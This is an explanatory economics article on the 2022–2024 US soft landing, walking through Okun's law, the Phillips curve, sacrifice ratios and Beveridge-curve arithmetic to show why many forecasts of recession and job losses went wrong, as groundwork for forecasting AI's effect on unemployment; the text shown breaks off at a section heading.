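# What the 2022–2024 soft landing teaches about forecasting AI's effect on unemployment

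## How do economic models link output, inflation and unemployment?

A soft landing is a fall in inflation to near the central bank's target without a recession or a large rise in unemployment. The United States had one between 2022 and 2024. *Successful vs. Failed Disinflations* (Neely and Cole, 2026) reports that inflation peaked at 7.1 percent in June 2022 and then fell without a large drop in production or employment, although many economists had used standard models to argue that this could not happen. Economists now use models of the same family to forecast how many jobs artificial intelligence (AI) will eliminate, so it matters why the models went wrong. They rest on a few equations, most of them short.

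### Output and unemployment

The unemployment rate is the share of the labour force that has no job and is looking for one. The labour force is everyone who either has a job or is looking for one, so people who give up looking are no longer counted in the rate.

Potential output is the output an economy can sustain without pushing inflation up. It grows as technology improves and as the economy adds machines and workers. The output gap is the percentage difference between actual and potential output, so an economy that makes $98 of goods for every $100 it could sustain has a gap of −2 percent. The natural rate of unemployment is the rate at which inflation is stable. It is never zero, because people take time to move between jobs.

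Economists cannot observe potential output or the natural rate of unemployment, so they infer both from data, with wide margins of error. Macmillan's *Inflation, Unemployment, and the Phillips Curve*, a chapter of a standard textbook, cites a study whose best estimate of the US natural rate in 1990 was 6.2 percent, although at the 95 percent confidence level the data were consistent with anything between 5.1 and 7.7. By that estimate, an unemployment rate of 6 percent could have meant either an overheated labour market or a slack one.

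Okun's law, which the economist Arthur Okun reported in 1962, connects output to unemployment. In its gap form it reads

u − u* = β(Y − Y*)

where u is the unemployment rate, u* the natural rate, Y − Y* the output gap in percent, and β, a negative number, is Okun's coefficient. Okun's own estimates, as Owyang and Sekhposyan (2012) report them, imply that output 3 points below trend goes with unemployment about 1 point higher. More recent US estimates are somewhat larger: Ball, Leigh and Loungani (2013), in *Okun's Law*, put β at −0.4 or −0.5. Take −0.5 and a natural rate of 4 percent. If output is 2 percent below potential, unemployment should be 5 percent.

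The growth form dispenses with the unobservable quantities:

Δu = α + βΔY

Here Δu is the change in unemployment over a year, ΔY is output growth, and α is a constant. Suppose potential output grows by 2 percent a year and β is −0.4. Then α is 0.8, and a year of 2 percent growth leaves unemployment unchanged, a year of no growth raises it by 0.8 points, and a year of 4 percent growth lowers it by 0.8 points. Ball and colleagues point out that the growth form follows from the gap form only if the natural rate is constant and potential output grows at a steady pace. If new technology lifts potential growth from 2 to 3 percent, then 3 percent growth holds unemployment steady, but the equation with α still at 0.8 predicts a fall of 0.4 points.

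If firms could raise output only by adding workers, 1 percent more output would take roughly 1.5 percent more employment. The coefficient is only about a half for two reasons. Hiring and firing are costly, so firms first adjust hours and effort. New jobs also draw people into the labour force, so unemployment falls by less than employment rises. This explanation assumes that output changes because demand, or spending, changes. Unusual movements in productivity or labour force participation end up in the equation's error term.

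Published coefficients can be compared only when they are in the same units. The Cleveland Fed's *Reconciling Recent Strong Output Growth with Rising Unemployment* (2026) gives a figure of −0.067 for 1948 to 2022, which looks tiny beside −0.4, but it applies to each point of annualised growth in a single quarter, which adds only about a quarter of a percent to output. Per full percent of output, the figure is about −0.27, close to the −0.29 that Ball and colleagues obtain from quarterly changes. When they add the two preceding quarters of growth, the total effect rises to −0.43, because firms take time to adjust their workforces. Economists have long disputed whether the coefficient is stable over the decades.

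### Unemployment and inflation

The Phillips curve, named after A. W. Phillips, who in 1958 found that British wages rose faster when unemployment was low, gives inflation three sources:

π = πᵉ − b(u − u*) + v

Inflation (π) equals expected inflation (πᵉ), minus b times labour market slack, plus supply shocks (v). Slack is unemployment minus the natural rate, and b measures how strongly inflation responds to it. A supply shock is a change in what the economy can produce at a given cost. A jump in the oil price makes v positive, and an oil glut makes it negative.

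Doug Elmendorf, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, explained the mechanism at a San Francisco Fed event (*Welcoming remarks and policy trade-offs of running a hot economy*, 2019). When unemployment is low, businesses compete for workers and raise wages. If wages rise faster than productivity, costs go up and firms pass them on in prices. Managers also feel freer to raise prices when they expect competitors to do so, which is why the equation includes expected inflation.

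The same equation can imply that lowering inflation takes a deep recession or no extra unemployment, depending on how much inflation people expect. Suppose inflation is 6 percent, the supply shock that caused it has passed, and b is 0.4. If people expect next year's inflation to match this year's, which economists call adaptive expectations, inflation stays at 6 percent as long as unemployment is at its natural rate. Keeping unemployment 2.5 points above the natural rate for a year would lower inflation to 5 percent, and reaching 2 percent would take four such years. If people instead trust the central bank and keep expecting 2 percent, their expectations are "anchored", and inflation returns to 2 percent with no extra unemployment.

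By 2019 the evidence favoured anchoring. Elmendorf cited an estimate by Fed economists that holding unemployment one percentage point below the natural rate indefinitely would ultimately add only a quarter of a point to inflation. The curve had also flattened, meaning that b had shrunk. A flat curve lets a central bank tolerate low unemployment with little extra inflation. But Richard Clarida, then the Fed's vice chair, warned at the same event that if expectations do become unanchored and slack is the only remedy, a flat curve means it takes a great deal of slack to bring inflation back down.

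### From "inflation must fall" to "unemployment must rise"

The sacrifice ratio measures the cost of disinflation as the output lost, in percent of one year's GDP, for each percentage point by which inflation falls. Ball (1994), in *What Determines the Sacrifice Ratio?*, describes a calculation for the early 1980s, when the Fed under Paul Volcker used tight monetary policy to bring down US inflation. Inflation fell by 6.7 points between 1981 and 1985. Over those years, the annual gaps between unemployment and an assumed natural rate of 6 percent added up to 9.5 points. By Okun's law, each of those points meant a loss of about 2 percent of a year's GDP, or 19 percent in total. Dividing 19 by 6.7 gives a ratio of 2.8. Ball's own method, which measures lost output against a trend line drawn from the start of the disinflation to a year after its end, gives 1.8 for nearly the same episode.

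To forecast how much unemployment will accompany a fall in inflation, economists multiply the required fall by the sacrifice ratio to get the lost output, then by Okun's coefficient (ignoring its sign) to get the extra unemployment. The Macmillan chapter uses 5 as a typical sacrifice ratio. Reducing inflation from 6 to 2 percent would then mean losing 4 × 5 = 20 percent of a year's GDP and adding 10 point-years of unemployment, which a central bank could spread as 5 extra points for two years or 1 extra point for a decade. In June 2022, inflation was 7.1 percent against a target of 2, so the same calculation gives nearly 13 point-years, or about 7 with the Volcker-era ratio of 2.8. Either would have meant a serious recession or a very long slump.

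The choice of ratio therefore changes the unemployment forecast by several percentage points, and the published estimates do not settle which ratio to use. *How Large is the Output Cost of Disinflation?* (2022), a Federal Reserve staff paper, runs the same hypothetical disinflation through 40 estimated models of the US economy and finds ratios that are high by historical standards. But *Post-Pandemic Disinflation in the Historical Context* (2025), from the National Bureau of Economic Research, finds that the median ratio for the post-pandemic disinflation across 24 advanced economies was close to zero, the lowest of any period since 1970.

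Ball interprets the ratio as the output lost when a cut in demand lowers inflation, and he states that this is correct only if no supply shocks intervene. A forecaster who applies a ratio from the Volcker years to inflation that came largely from disrupted supply will overstate the unemployment needed to end it, because part of that inflation will go away when supply recovers.

### Vacancies, separations and job finding

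Okun's law gives a total for unemployment without any account of how people come to be unemployed. A second family of models starts from the flows. Let s be the separation rate, the share of employed people who leave or lose their jobs each month, and f the job-finding rate, the share of unemployed people who find one. Unemployment holds steady when the flow in equals the flow out:

s(1 − u) = fu, which gives u = s/(s + f)

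Mankiw's *Job Loss, Job Finding, and the Natural Rate of Unemployment* gives an example in which 1 percent of workers lose or leave their jobs each month and 20 percent of the unemployed find work. The unemployment rate then settles at 0.01/0.21, or about 5 percent.

The job-finding rate depends in turn on how many vacancies there are for each job seeker. The matching function expresses this as though hiring were a kind of production, with vacancies V and unemployed people U as the inputs and hires H as the output:

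H = μV^σU^(1−σ), so that f = H/U = μ(V/U)^σ

The parameter μ is matching efficiency, which is high when job seekers suit the jobs on offer, and σ measures how strongly hiring responds to vacancies. Andrew Figura, a Fed economist, and Christopher Waller, a Fed governor, estimated μ at 0.27 and σ at 0.3 from US data for 2009 to 2019 in *What does the Beveridge curve tell us about the likelihood of a soft landing?* (2022).

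Putting the job-finding rate into the formula for u produces the Beveridge curve, the inverse relation between the vacancy rate and the unemployment rate. The curve is steep where vacancies are plentiful, because employers there are mostly competing for the same few job seekers, so losing a vacancy reduces hiring only slightly. With the two estimates above and the separation rate of 1.1 percent that Figura and Waller assume, two vacancies per unemployed person imply unemployment of 3.2 percent and vacancies equal to 6.4 percent of the labour force. If vacancies fall by 2.5 points, to 3.9 percent, unemployment rises by 0.7 points, to 3.9 percent. A further fall of only 1.5 points raises unemployment by another 0.9 points.

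All of this assumes a constant separation rate. If separations rise by half while there is one vacancy per job seeker, unemployment rises from 3.9 to 5.8 percent and the curve shifts outward. Worse matching also shifts it outward. In their survey of this literature, Elsby, Michaels and Ratner (2014) treat changes in vacancy creation as the main cause of movements along the curve over the business cycle. Unemployment forecasts therefore depend a good deal on whether employers respond to a shock by withdrawing vacancies or by laying people off.

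### Structural models and reduced-form relations

Okun and Phillips both began with patterns in data. A pattern estimated from past data, without a model of the behaviour behind it, is called a reduced-form relation. A structural model derives patterns from assumptions about what households, firms and policymakers want and what constrains them, so that it should still hold when conditions change.

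Robert Lucas made the distinction famous in 1976 with an argument economists call the Lucas critique. The Minneapolis Fed's *Modern Macroeconomic Models as Tools for Economic Policy* (2010) illustrates it with investment and interest rates. If the Fed changes its rule for setting rates, firms' expectations change, so the estimated relation between investment and interest rates must change too, even though firms' technology and people's preferences stay the same. An estimated relation can therefore forecast well while a policy regime lasts but give misleading forecasts once it ends.

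Okun's coefficient depends heavily on how people and firms behave. Ball and colleagues estimate it at −0.15 in Japan and −0.85 in Spain, and they point to Japan's tradition of lifetime employment and Spain's heavy use of temporary contracts. If employers changed those practices, the coefficient would presumably change too. The matching function has a theoretical basis, but its parameters could also change with behaviour, and the estimates used here come from a single decade.

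Forecasters mix the two approaches because each has strengths the other lacks. The Cleveland Fed's *Macroeconomic Models, Forecasting, and Policymaking* (2011) describes structural models as often sacrificing forecasting accuracy for theory, and purely statistical models as accurate while policy stays the same but hard to interpret. Large central bank models fall between the two. *The FRB/US Model* (Brayton, Laubach and Reifschneider, 2014) describes a Fed model in which households and firms plan ahead, but whose builders let historical data shape the equations more than a strict theorist would. It is not always obvious whether a model is structural. Economists believed the Fed's first large model was, until the inflation of the 1970s showed otherwise.

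Forecasters also adjust the models' results using their own judgement. Bernanke (2024) warned in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* that judgements which "paper over problems with the models" may delay recognition that the economy has changed.

### The chain in a disinflation forecast

A forecast of what it takes to bring inflation down joins these relations end to end:

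1. Interest rates to spending. The central bank raises its policy rate, borrowing becomes dearer, and households and firms buy fewer houses, cars and machines.
2. Spending to output. Firms that sell less produce less, and output falls below potential, provided potential output has not itself moved.
3. Output to unemployment. Firms need fewer workers, and Okun's law supplies the number. A more detailed forecast splits this link into fewer vacancies and more separations.
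4. Unemployment to inflation. Slack restrains wages and then prices, as in the Phillips curve, and lower inflation gradually brings down expected inflation.

When Brayton and colleagues raised the policy rate by 1 percentage point in the Federal Reserve's FRB/US model, the output gap fell by at most 0.4 points, which by Okun's law means about 0.2 points of extra unemployment, and inflation fell by at most 0.08 points. Those figures assume that people form expectations from past patterns. If people instead fully understand how the model economy works, the effects shrink to 0.1 and 0.02, partly because they expect the rate rise to fade sooner. Inflation responds little in either case, and the model's price equations are estimated on data from the period of low and stable inflation that began in the mid-1980s.

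In the Phillips curve itself, inflation can fall without job losses if supply improves or expected inflation drops. A forecaster who works backward from an inflation target to the unemployment required to reach it assumes that inflation can fall only through higher unemployment.

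## What did forecasters expect in 2022, and what happened?

In a London speech on 20 June 2022, Lawrence Summers, a Harvard economist and former US Treasury secretary, argued that containing inflation would take five years of 6 percent unemployment, two years of 7.5 percent or one year of 10 percent (Mellor 2022, *5 years at 6% unemployment or 1 year at 10%*). US unemployment was then 3.6 percent.

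All three of Summers's options add up to 5 point-years of unemployment above a baseline of 5 percent. With an Okun's coefficient of −0.5, that means losing 10 percent of a year's GDP. Inflation had to fall by 5.1 points, so the implied sacrifice ratio, the percentage of a year's GDP lost per point of disinflation, is about 2. Ball measured a ratio of 1.8 for the Volcker disinflation, so Summers in effect assumed that lowering inflation by a point would require about as much lost output as it had in the early 1980s. Unemployment then stayed below 5 percent in every month through the end of 2024, so none of the 5 point-years occurred.

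### Forecasts from wages and vacancies

Summers had made the argument at greater length in April with Alex Domash, a Harvard researcher, in *A Labor Market View on the Risks of a U.S. Hard Landing* (Domash and Summers, 2022). They started from job vacancies, which stood at 1.7 per unemployed person, the highest ratio in 70 years. Based on how vacancies and resignations had moved with unemployment before the pandemic, they estimated that the labour market was as tight as it would once have been with unemployment below 2 percent.

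Domash and Summers then estimated a Phillips curve that relates wage growth to the tightness of the labour market over the past year and a weighted average of the past three years' inflation, a proxy for expected inflation. Median wages were already rising by 6.5 percent a year. Domash and Summers ran eight scenarios for December 2022, including one in which vacancies fell to 1 per job seeker and inflation to 4.5 percent, and wage growth rose in all eight. Slowing wage growth to 4 percent by 2024 would require 5.4 percent unemployment, and slowing it to 3 percent would require 8.4 percent.

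Forecasters also had a historical pattern to go on. Since 1955, a recession had followed within two years of every quarter with wage growth above 5 percent and unemployment below 5 percent. But there were only 11 such quarters, and neighbouring quarters belong to the same boom, so the pattern was based on very few independent cases.

Wage growth began to fall within months. A year later, Preston Mui of Employ America, a group that campaigns for full employment and had long criticised these models, compared them with the data in *Misled by the Phillips Curve* (2023). Mui found that the labour market had stayed tighter than Domash and Summers assumed, with 1.84 vacancies per unemployed person in the second half of 2022, and that inflation had stayed higher, at 6.45 percent in December. Their model should therefore have predicted even faster wage growth than they published. Mui blames the model's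 measure of expected inflation, a three-year average of past inflation. It kept rising after inflation itself had begun to fall, because the high inflation of 2022 was replacing the low inflation of 2019 and 2020 in the average. By the end of 2024, median wage growth was a little above 4 percent, with unemployment at 4.1 percent instead of 5.4.

*Understanding US Inflation during the COVID-19 Era* (Ball, Leigh and Mishra, September 2022) was more careful, projecting how inflation would move if unemployment followed a given path without forecasting unemployment itself. The paper measured core inflation by the median price change across consumer goods and services, which removes the influence of extreme movements in a few industries. It explained core inflation by ten-year inflation expectations, the ratio of vacancies to unemployment, and the delayed effect of earlier price shocks, such as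 those in energy.

For each unemployment path, they varied their assumptions about whether the Beveridge curve, which had shifted outward in the pandemic, would return to its old position, and about whether expected inflation would fall back to its earlier level or drift upward with actual inflation.

| Assumed path of unemployment | Core inflation in December 2024 |
|---|---|
| Fed's September 2022 projection, peaking at 4.4% | 2.5 to 6.3% |
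| International Monetary Fund's forecast, peaking at 5.6% | 2.3 to 4.8% |
| Summers's two years at 7.5% | 1.6 to 3.3% |

On this measure the Fed's target corresponds to about 2.6 percent. On the Fed's path, inflation reached that level only under the most favourable combination of assumptions, and Ball, Leigh and Mishra concluded that policymakers would probably have to push unemployment higher. Ball said in Brookings's summary, *Understanding US inflation during the COVID-19 era* (2022), that "quite-optimistic assumptions" might deliver something close to what the Fed expected.

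Median inflation was about 3.8 percent in December 2024, inside the projected range for the Fed's path but still more than a point above the median rate equivalent to the Fed's target. The model overstated inflation for much of the way down, however. Mui gave the model the actual figures for vacancies, unemployment, expectations and price shocks, so its errors did not come from failing to foresee those inputs. For the five months to July 2023, it estimated annualised inflation of 5.75 to 7 percent, when the true rate was mostly below 5. Five of its six largest errors in the 462 months since January 1985 came after September 2022.

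### The odds of a recession

Other forecasters estimated the chance of a recession. In July 2022, Bloomberg's research arm put the chance of one within twelve months at 38 percent (Fortune 2022), up from zero a few months before. By October its model, which combined 13 economic and financial indicators, had reached 100 percent. The model also gave a 25 percent chance of a recession within ten months and 73 percent within eleven, according to BNN Bloomberg. Taken literally, these odds meant a 75 percent chance that the recession would begin in the eleventh or twelfth month, and no record of recession forecasting supports such precision.

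Economists answering surveys were less certain but also thought a recession more likely than not. In October 2022, the Wall Street Journal polled 66 economists, who gave an average recession probability of 63 percent, up from 49 percent in July (investingLive, 2022). Among forecasters who expected a soft landing, Goldman Sachs put the odds of a recession at 35 percent until June 2023 (Daniel, 2023). Yardeni Research (2023) put the odds of a hard landing at 40 percent in January 2023, when the consensus was 60 percent.

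No recession occurred. The Brier score is the squared difference between a probability forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

| Forecaster | Date | Chance of recession | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg's model | July 2022 | 38% | 0.14 |
| Bloomberg's model | October 2022 | 100% | 1.00 |
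| Wall Street Journal survey | October 2022 | 63% | 0.40 |
| Yardeni Research | January 2023 | 40% | 0.16 |
| Goldman Sachs | Early 2023 | 35% | 0.12 |

One outcome cannot show that a 63 percent forecast was wrong, because an event with a 63 percent chance fails to happen more than a third of the time. Only the 100 percent forecast was refuted. Polls that ask whether economists expect a recession are easier to misread. They report the share who say yes, not the probability of a recession, and omit how confident each economist is. *Over two thirds of economists believe a recession is likely to hit* (Bove, 2022) described a June survey of 49 macroeconomists, and in December 70 percent of the economists Bloomberg polled expected a recession within a year.

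The surveys' growth forecasts are better evidence of a shared mistake, because nearly all of them were too low. The Wall Street Journal's panel expected output to shrink in each of the first two quarters of 2023. The 38 forecasters in the Philadelphia Fed's *Fourth Quarter 2022 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2022) expected growth of 0.7 percent in 2023 and saw a nearly even chance of contraction in every quarter. The 16 forecasters in the Philadelphia Fed's *Livingston Survey* of December 2022 expected output to shrink at an annual rate of 1 percent in the second half of 2023, but it grew at a rate of about 4 percent.

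### Those who expected a soft landing

In March 2022 Fed policymakers, like professional forecasters at the time, forecast a soft landing, with inflation below 3 percent and unemployment below 4 percent by 2023. Domash and Summers called these projections implausible, but both had come true by the last quarter of 2023. But the Fed had expected inflation of 4.3 percent in 2022, and it was nearly 6 percent. The Fed had also planned to end that year with its policy rate at 1.9 percent, but ended it at 4.4 percent.

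Most of the optimists based their case on the labour market. Figura and Waller had argued in July 2022 that employers could cut vacancies instead of jobs. Philipp Carlsson-Szlezak and Paul Swartz, economists at the Boston Consulting Group, wrote in January 2023 that wage growth could moderate while the labour market stayed tight. They cautioned that much of the fall in inflation up to then came from energy and durable goods, and thought a lasting decline would need slower wage growth. In July 2023 the Roosevelt Institute's *The US Economy Is Still on the Path to a Soft Landing* noted that unemployment below 4 percent had gone with stable inflation in 2018 and 2019, and argued that wage growth follows hiring and job changes more closely than the level of employment.

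Being right about inflation in 2021 did not help forecasters much in 2022. Summers had warned early that inflation was coming, when most economists disagreed. Cowen observes in *Economists Finally Have a Good Excuse for Being Wrong* that Summers's later recession warning came from the same model of aggregate demand. In December 2023 Summers told Axios (*Why everyone was so wrong about the 2023 economy*) that he had always described recession as a significant risk, not a certainty, and that inflation had fallen more than he expected given the economy's strength.

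### What happened through 2024

The Fed's policymakers had grown gloomier by December 2022. Each of them submits projections that assume the interest rates he or she thinks appropriate, and the Fed publishes the medians. The medians below come from the Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2023), beside the outcomes as the government first reported them. Growth and inflation are measured from the fourth quarter of one year to the fourth quarter of the next, and unemployment is the fourth-quarter average. The Fed targets PCE inflation, which is based on the price index for personal consumption expenditures. Core PCE inflation excludes food and energy.

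| Percent | 2023 forecast | 2023 outcome | 2024 forecast | 2024 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth | 0.5 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Unemployment | 4.6 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| PCE inflation | 3.1 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Core PCE inflation | 3.5 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Fed's policy rate, end of year | 5.1 | 5.4 | 4.1 | 4.4 |

Growth and unemployment in 2023 both fell outside the range of Fed officials' individual projections, which ran from −0.5 to 1.0 percent for growth and from 4.0 to 5.3 percent for unemployment. Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, said the median projections would not qualify as a recession because growth was positive. Apricitas Economics pointed out that, in modern American history, unemployment had never risen as much as the Fed forecast without a recession.

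Job openings fell, as the Fed intended, from a peak of about 12 million in March 2022 to about 7.6 million at the end of 2024. Openings per unemployed person dropped from 2 to about 1.1. Unemployment hardly moved at first. It was as low as 3.4 percent in April 2023, according to Equitable Growth's *As the U.S. labor market stabilizes*, and reached 4.3 percent in July 2024 before falling to 4.1 percent in December.

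### How much of the Fed's error was a growth error?

For 2023 the Fed's median was wrong by 2.6 points on growth and 0.8 points on unemployment. Okun's law makes it possible to ask whether these were two mistakes or one. Take the unemployment forecast of 4.6 percent, and use Okun's coefficient β to correct it for the growth that nobody expected:

u = 4.6 + β(3.1 − 0.5)

With β at −0.4, correcting for actual growth lowers the unemployment forecast by 1.04 points, to 3.6 percent. Unemployment was 3.8 percent, so knowing growth in advance would have turned a forecast that was too high into one that was 0.2 points too low.

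The corrected unemployment forecast depends on the coefficient and the growth figure. The Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2024) gives 2.6 percent for 2023 growth, an estimate officials made in December 2023, before the data were in. The table shows the corrected forecast with either growth figure, for the range of coefficients in the previous section.

| Okun's coefficient | Growth of 2.6% | Growth of 3.1% |
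|---|---|---|
| −0.27 | 4.0% | 3.9% |
| −0.4 | 3.8% | 3.6% |
| −0.5 | 3.6% | 3.3% |

Even the smallest correction, just under 0.6 points, accounts for about 70 percent of the error. Correcting the professional forecasts gives a similar result. In November 2022 the forecasters expected unemployment to average 4.2 percent in 2023, with growth of 0.7 percent. A year later the Philadelphia Fed's *Fourth Quarter 2023 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2023) put growth at 2.4 percent. With a coefficient of −0.4, the additional 1.7 points of growth lower their unemployment forecast to 3.5 percent, close to the actual average of 3.6.

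The 0.8-point miss on unemployment was well within the typical range of forecasting errors, but the 2.6-point miss on growth was far outside it. The Fed publishes the typical size of past errors, and for forecasts made in winter for the following year, it is 1.1 points for unemployment and 1.6 points for growth.

Okun's law is less accurate when used to forecast unemployment from scratch. Growth of 3.1 percent was 1.3 points above the 1.8 percent that Fed officials considered sustainable, which should have lowered unemployment by about 0.5 points from 3.6 percent at the end of 2022. Unemployment instead rose by 0.2 points, so the law missed by 0.7. The correction worked better because the Fed's forecast already included a larger rise in unemployment than the law implies. The median forecast for growth was 0.5 percent, 1.3 points below the sustainable rate. Under the law, that would have added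 0.5 points to unemployment, but the median forecast was a rise of 0.9.

Officials had some reason to forecast a larger rise in unemployment than Okun's law implied. In 2022 output grew by only 0.7 percent, yet unemployment fell from 4.2 to 3.6 percent when the law pointed to a rise of 0.4 points. Officials may have expected part of that gap to reverse, and part of it did. Over 2022 and 2023 together, the law implies a fall of 0.1 points, and unemployment fell by 0.4. That miss is much smaller than in either year alone, and later revisions that raised measured growth in 2022 make it smaller still. So the link between output and unemployment held, but loosely. The error in the growth forecasts implied an error in the unemployment forecasts of roughly the right size, but the link could still be off by most of a point in a single year.

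Two other links in the chain did worse, and a better version of Okun's law would have fixed neither. The first is the effect of interest rates on spending and output. The Fed raised its policy rate to 5.4 percent, above the 5.1 percent its officials had assumed, but output still grew by 2.6 points more than they expected. The second is the effect of slack on inflation. Unemployment was 0.8 points lower than forecast, so under a Phillips curve with a slope of 0.4, inflation should have been about 0.3 points higher than forecast. Instead, it was 0.3 points lower.

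### The Sahm rule

In the summer of 2024 another historical pattern gave a false alarm. Claudia Sahm, a former Fed economist and one of the few who had not thought a 2023 recession inevitable, had devised a rule for recognising recessions early, so that the government could send out support payments before a recession was officially declared. Under the rule, a recession has probably begun when the three-month average of the unemployment rate is at least 0.5 percentage points above the lowest such average in the preceding twelve months. The rule had signalled every US recession since 1970 near its start.

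Unemployment for May, June and July 2024 was first reported as 4.0, 4.1 and 4.3 percent, an average of 4.13. That was 0.53 percentage points above the earlier low of 3.6, so the rule signalled a recession. Output kept growing, at an annual rate of about 3 percent in the third quarter, and Sahm herself said the country was not in recession.

The Sahm rule gives the same signal whatever the reason for a rise in unemployment. In a downturn, unemployment rises because firms lay people off. But when many people start looking for work, partly because of immigration, it can rise even as employment and output grow. Much of the 2024 increase came from this growth in the number of people looking for work, so a half-point gap was a weaker sign of recession than in earlier decades. Both the Sahm rule and the pattern Domash and Summers identified had held without exception for more than half a century,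 and they failed within two years of each other.

### How complete was the landing?

By the end of 2024, PCE inflation had fallen from 7.1 percent to about 2.5 percent, 4.6 of the 5.1 points needed to reach the 2 percent target. Unemployment was half a point higher than in mid-2022, and no recession had occurred. This counts as a soft landing because inflation only has to come near the target.

The remaining half-point has not gone away. In August 2026, Money and Banking's *The Fed's Five Task Forces* argued that five years of above-target inflation were eroding the credibility the Fed had spent decades building. Inflation accelerated again in October 2026. The Associated Press reported in *U.S. Fed chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* (2026) that many officials on the Fed's rate-setting committee had signalled support for further rate increases, and that many of them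 blamed data-centre construction for faster price rises.

Inflation made nine-tenths of its descent from 7 percent with unemployment close to 4 percent. The 2022 forecasts, including Summers's 5 point-years of extra unemployment, concerned the whole descent. A defender of those forecasts could argue that the last half-point needed slack, which the Fed never got because unemployment never rose enough. The later data cannot settle this. Tariffs have raised prices since 2025 and the data-centre boom has added demand, so the inflation of 2026 is not simply what remained of the inflation of 2022.

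## Why did job openings fall without mass layoffs?

Between March 2022 and the end of 2024, US job openings fell by more than 4 million, over a third of the total, while the unemployment rate rose by only half a percentage point. Economists had argued in the summer of 2022 about whether this could happen. The two sides used nearly the same equations and disagreed mainly about layoffs, for which neither had an equation.

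### The argument from past cycles

In July 2022 Olivier Blanchard, Domash and Summers relied mainly on the historical record in *Bad News for the Fed from the Beveridge Space*, a brief for the Peterson Institute for International Economics. Summarizing it in *U.S. job matching holds up, keeping a soft landing in sight*, Horwich (2022) wrote that vacancies had never come down since the 1950s without a significant rise in unemployment. Money and Banking's *Can vacancies plunge without a significant rise of unemployment?* similarly found, in monthly data starting in 1951, that every large fall in vacancies per unemployed person had come with a recession.

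The brief also argued that unemployment would have to settle at a higher level than before the pandemic. Blanchard, Domash and Summers estimated that matching efficiency, the μ of the matching function, had fallen by 20 percent. In their version of the Beveridge curve, unemployment equals hires divided by the rate at which the unemployed find work:

u = H / (μ(V/U)^σ)

They treated 2019, when there were 1.2 vacancies per unemployed person, as a year of balance. At that ratio and an unchanged hiring rate, a 20 percent fall in μ multiplies unemployment by 1/0.8, raising it from 3.6 to 4.5 percent. Their estimate of the natural rate, which also allowed for more movement of workers between jobs, rose from 3.6 to 4.9 percent, according to Macro Hive's *Is US Unemployment About to Rise*. The same method gave 4.8 percent in Money and Banking, or 6.3 percent with the 2010s as the period of balance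 instead of 2019. Actual unemployment was 3.6 percent, and lowering inflation through slack would require unemployment above the natural rate, so these estimates implied substantial job losses.

### The reply from a steep curve

In their 29 July reply, Figura and Waller accepted that such a large fall in vacancies without a recession would be unprecedented, but argued that the starting point was unprecedented too. According to the Dallas Fed, the vacancy rate never exceeded 5 percent between 2000 and 2019, and in 2022 it peaked above 7 percent. That put the economy on the steep part of the Beveridge curve, where withdrawing vacancies reduces hiring only slightly.

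Figura and Waller calculate that a fall in the vacancy rate from 7 to 4.6 percent raises unemployment by 0.66 percentage points, while a fall of the same size from 4.6 to 2.2 percent raises it by 1.45 points. They set σ at 0.3 and matching efficiency 10 percent below its pre-pandemic level. Past downturns had begun with vacancy rates around 4.6 percent, so they provided little evidence about the effect of a fall from 7 percent.

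Layoffs also make the record harder to interpret. When a recession begins, employers withdraw vacancies and lay people off at the same time. Fewer vacancies move the economy down its Beveridge curve, while more layoffs push the curve outward. The observed combinations of vacancies and unemployment then trace a fairly flat line, so vacancies seem to fall only when unemployment rises a lot, even if each underlying curve is steep.

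Bloomberg's *Is a 'Soft Landing' Plausible at This Point?* (2022) reported that Blanchard, Domash and Summers accused the Fed paper of "misleading conclusions, errors, and factual mistakes" and argued that vacancies were very unlikely to return to normal without a major increase in unemployment. At the end of August, Summers and Domash (2022) repeated that there was no historical example of this happening.

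### The arithmetic

Suppose hires are proportional to v^0.3 × u^0.7, with unemployment at 3.5 percent and the vacancy rate at 7 percent, roughly the position in early 2022. In the steady state, flows into and out of unemployment are equal:

s(1 − u) = μv^0.3 u^0.7

The starting values give s/μ = 0.0447. The equation depends on s and μ only through this ratio. With μ at 0.243, the ratio implies that 1.1 percent of workers leave or lose their jobs each month. If the vacancy rate falls to 4.6 percent and s/μ stays the same, the equation gives an unemployment rate of 4.15 percent.

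Vacancies fall by a third, but the monthly chance that an unemployed person finds work falls only from 30 to 25 percent. The ratio of vacancies to job seekers falls 45 percent, from 2 to 1.1, but the job-finding rate falls only about 16 percent because its elasticity with respect to that ratio, σ, is 0.3.

If separations rise by a quarter as well, unemployment reaches 5.6 percent. The table gives steady-state unemployment for other combinations.

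| Vacancy rate | Separations unchanged | Up 15% | Up 25% | Up 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 3.5% | 4.2% | 4.7% | 6.0% |
| 4.6% | 4.2% | 5.0% | 5.6% | 7.1% |

A 25 percent rise in separations adds 1.2 points to unemployment even if vacancies don't fall, nearly twice as much as a one-third drop in vacancies. Separations rose about 20 percent around the 2001 recession and 50 percent between 2007 and 2009, according to Figura and Waller's 2022 note. A 50 percent rise would have brought unemployment close to the 7.5 percent that Summers named in June.

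The shape of the curve matters much less. If hires stay fixed along it and σ is still 0.3, unemployment rises from 3.5 percent to 3.5 × (7/4.6)^(0.3/0.7), or 4.19 percent. Figura and Waller's version gives 4.15. Horwich reports that Simon Mongey, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed, blamed the pessimism of Blanchard, Domash and Summers on their assumption of fixed hiring, but that assumption adds only 0.04 points here. The choice of σ matters more. Blanchard, Domash and Summers read earlier research as supporting anything from 0.3 to 0.5, and at 0.5 Figura and Waller's equation gives about 5.1 percent, an uncomfortable rise but still far smaller than in a typical recession.

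Whether a forecast showed unemployment rising by less than a point or a recession therefore depended on its assumption about layoffs. Figura and Waller chose a value for the separation rate, s, and then varied it. They judged that layoffs would stay low because a vacancy rate of 4.6 percent is still high by historical standards, and employers tend to lay people off when demand for labour is weak. They also said that a rise of 25 percent or more in separations would rule out a soft landing. Blanchard, Domash and Summers had no separation rate in their formula. Layoffs entered their forecast through the historical record, in which vacancies had always fallen during recessions. They were in effect forecasting a recession, which did not happen.

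### Vacancies and layoffs after 2022

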